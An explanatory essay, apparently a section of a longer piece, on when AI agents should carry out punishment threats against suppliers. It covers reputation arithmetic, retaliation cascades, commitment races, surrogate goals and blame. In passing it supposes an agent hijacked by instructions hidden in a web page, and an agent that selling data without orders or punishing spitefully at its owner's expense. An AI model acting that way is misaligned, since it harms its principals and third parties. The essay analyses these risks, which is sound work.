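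### Two hundred suppliers

If nobody can inspect how an agent works, its past conduct is the best evidence of what it will do. Clifton notes that agents may become credible by repeatedly keeping their word. An agent that negotiates similar contracts all day has far more opportunities to do this than a government. Its disputes also resemble each other much more than the Berlin crisis resembled the Cuban one, so its conduct in one dispute is better evidence of what it will do in the next.

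In Kreps and Wilson's model, even a tiny suspicion that an agent is tough can deter challengers when 200 of them are waiting. But this assumes that all 200 see the agent's record and that they face the same agent throughout.

Suppose that cutting off the dishonest supplier would cost the shop $3,000, and that the shop loses $500 each time a supplier sells its data. The agent will deal with 200 more suppliers, and learning of the punishment lowers a supplier's chance of selling the data by 5 percentage points. If the record is public and nine out of ten suppliers check it, the expected saving is 200 × 0.9 × 0.05 × $500, or $4,500, and the agent should carry out its threat. If the record is private and only four suppliers hear of the punishment through gossip, the expected saving is 4 × 0.05 × $500, or $100, and the agent should let the offence pass. At least 120 of the 200 suppliers would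 have to hear of the punishment for the expected saving to cover its cost.

An update can reverse the answer even when the record is public.

| What happens to the record | Expected saving | Worth the $3,000 cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, with no update | $4,500 | Yes |
| Private, with no update | $100 | No |
| Public, but the shop changes models after 50 suppliers and the rest ignore the old record | $1,125 | No |
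| Public, with the same change of model, but the old record still lowers the chance of a sale by 3 points | $3,150 | Just |

The agent could also show its private record to each new supplier. If suppliers know that it can prove what it did, they may assume the worst if it stays silent. Clifton mentions that the possibility of proof is sometimes enough to make everyone disclose. Suppliers would have less reason to assume the worst here, because an agent that had never been robbed would also have nothing to show.

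The shop might do better to ask each supplier for a deposit, held by a third party and forfeited if the supplier sells the data. Punishing would then cost the shop nothing, so suppliers would have no reason to doubt the threat. Someone would still have to show that the supplier sold the data, which software can't do just by checking a payment record.

### Mistakes and chains of retaliation

Different suppliers may draw different conclusions from the same punishment. Suppose that 20 of the 180 that check the public record decide the agent is too quick to accuse people and refuse to deal with it, which costs the shop $100 each time. The shop saves $4,000 from the other 160 but loses $2,000 in business, a net gain of $2,000, so punishing is no longer worth $3,000. If most suppliers use agents built on the same few models, they may all react the same way, so a punishment could deter nearly everyone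 or drive nearly everyone away.

The agent may also punish the wrong party. If each of 200 honest suppliers has a 1% chance of appearing to have sold the data, the agent can expect to wrongly cut off two of them. An attacker might deliberately cause such a mistake by using an honest supplier's ID. These mistakes are unfair, and they weaken deterrence because good behaviour no longer fully protects a supplier.

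A person who reviews each punishment won't necessarily catch the mistakes. Hammond and colleagues recall that an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both crew members. Its operators had one minute to override it, but trusted it. The report also discusses Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to ensure nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead or incapacitated. Removing people from the decision made the threat more believable, but also made a false alarm less likely to be noticed.

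One punishment can set off others even when every agent follows its own rules correctly. Suppose the shop's agent cuts off a supplier, which then can't afford to deliver to a restaurant. The restaurant's agent fines the supplier, as it had promised to do to anyone who missed a delivery. The supplier then stops paying its haulier, whose agent has made a threat of its own. If each punishment leads to an average of 0.5 more, the expected total is two, including the first. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total is ten, and if each leads to one or more, the chain may continue indefinitely. The first agent has little reason to prevent this if other firms bear most of the losses.

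Agents that share a resource can get into a similar spiral. Hammond and colleagues explain that when one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more. They cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Far better models are now available, but agents still have an incentive to match what others take.

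Such chains of punishment between agents could spread as quickly as the crash of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms probably didn't cause that crash, and they weren't retaliating against each other, but they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. A pause in trading helped then, and a delay before each punishment would give agents time to correct a mistaken accusation. The delay would do little harm to the punisher's reputation, since the later suppliers don't need to learn of the punishment within seconds.

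### Threats of very large harms

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, worries about conflicts between much more powerful AI systems. It tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, and counts suffering that agents cause deliberately among the largest of these risks. No AI system has carried out a threat on anything like that scale, so the case for this concern is theoretical.

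The rule of thumb shows how reputation could contribute to such a disaster. C counts only what the threatener itself loses by punishing, so an agent that doesn't care about its victims will leave out their suffering. With enough later opponents, it could expect to gain from inflicting enormous harm even if the punishment made each of them only slightly more compliant. Some agents might not need a reputational reason to punish. Clifton adds that they might be spiteful, or might rather punish an opponent forever than accept a settlement they dislike.

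Making threats more credible might not help, because according to Clifton it could encourage agents to make more threats and increase losses overall. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can check the other's commitment until it has made its own, both may end up bound to fight. This example involves compellence, because each wants to make the other give something up, but an agent bound to carry out a failed deterrent threat has the same problem.

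The Center has proposed giving an AI system a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it will protect as if it were valuable. For example, the system might treat a threat to run computer simulations of clouds exactly as it treats a threat against the people it serves. An opponent could then threaten to simulate clouds and, if the system refused to give in, carry out the threat without hurting anybody. The opponent would keep its reputation for following through. But it would choose the harmless threat only if it was convinced that the system had this goal, and if threatening to simulate clouds took no more resources than threatening people.

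### Can an AI agent deserve punishment?

Suppose the dishonest supplier's AI agent decided to sell the data without orders from anyone at the company. Retribution would require the agent to be responsible for the decision and, on most accounts, able to understand the punishment as condemnation. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could meet these conditions. But if nothing that happens to the agent can be bad for it, even deleting it would not be punishment in the retributive sense.

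Copies make guilt harder to assign. Another copy of the same model might have sold the data in the same circumstances, but retributivists punish people for what they have done, so that copy would be innocent. If somebody split the guilty agent into two branches after the sale, each branch would have an equal claim to be the one that did it. An updated model may have none of the tendencies that led to the sale. If an attacker had taken over the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, the attacker would be to blame.

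The people behind the agent are more plausible targets. A manager who ordered the sale deserves blame, and one who carelessly let the agent sell anything deserves less. A manager whose agent was hijacked despite sensible precautions may have done nothing wrong. The law is unsettled even on who must pay for the damage. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, and that courts have decided few cases about what users and developers should expect of AI agents. When several agents cause harm together, it may be unclear how to divide responsibility among the people behind them.

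Cutting off the supplier would hurt its owners and perhaps its employees, some of whom had no part in the sale. This is easier to defend than a reprisal against a city, because the shop is only refusing to trade, and it doesn't need a right to punish to do that. Breaking into the supplier's computers in revenge would be harder to defend. So would persuading a marketplace to ban every copy of the model, because honest firms that use it would suffer for what one supplier's agent did.

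The shop may also not want an agent that punishes because it thinks somebody deserves it. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists punitiveness, along with spitefulness and sadism, among the malicious traits it studies in language models. A punitive agent might punish a supplier it had judged guilty, at the shop's expense, even if nobody else would ever hear about the punishment. A claim for compensation would serve the shop better, because it could recover some of the shop's loss without anyone having to decide whether software can be guilty.
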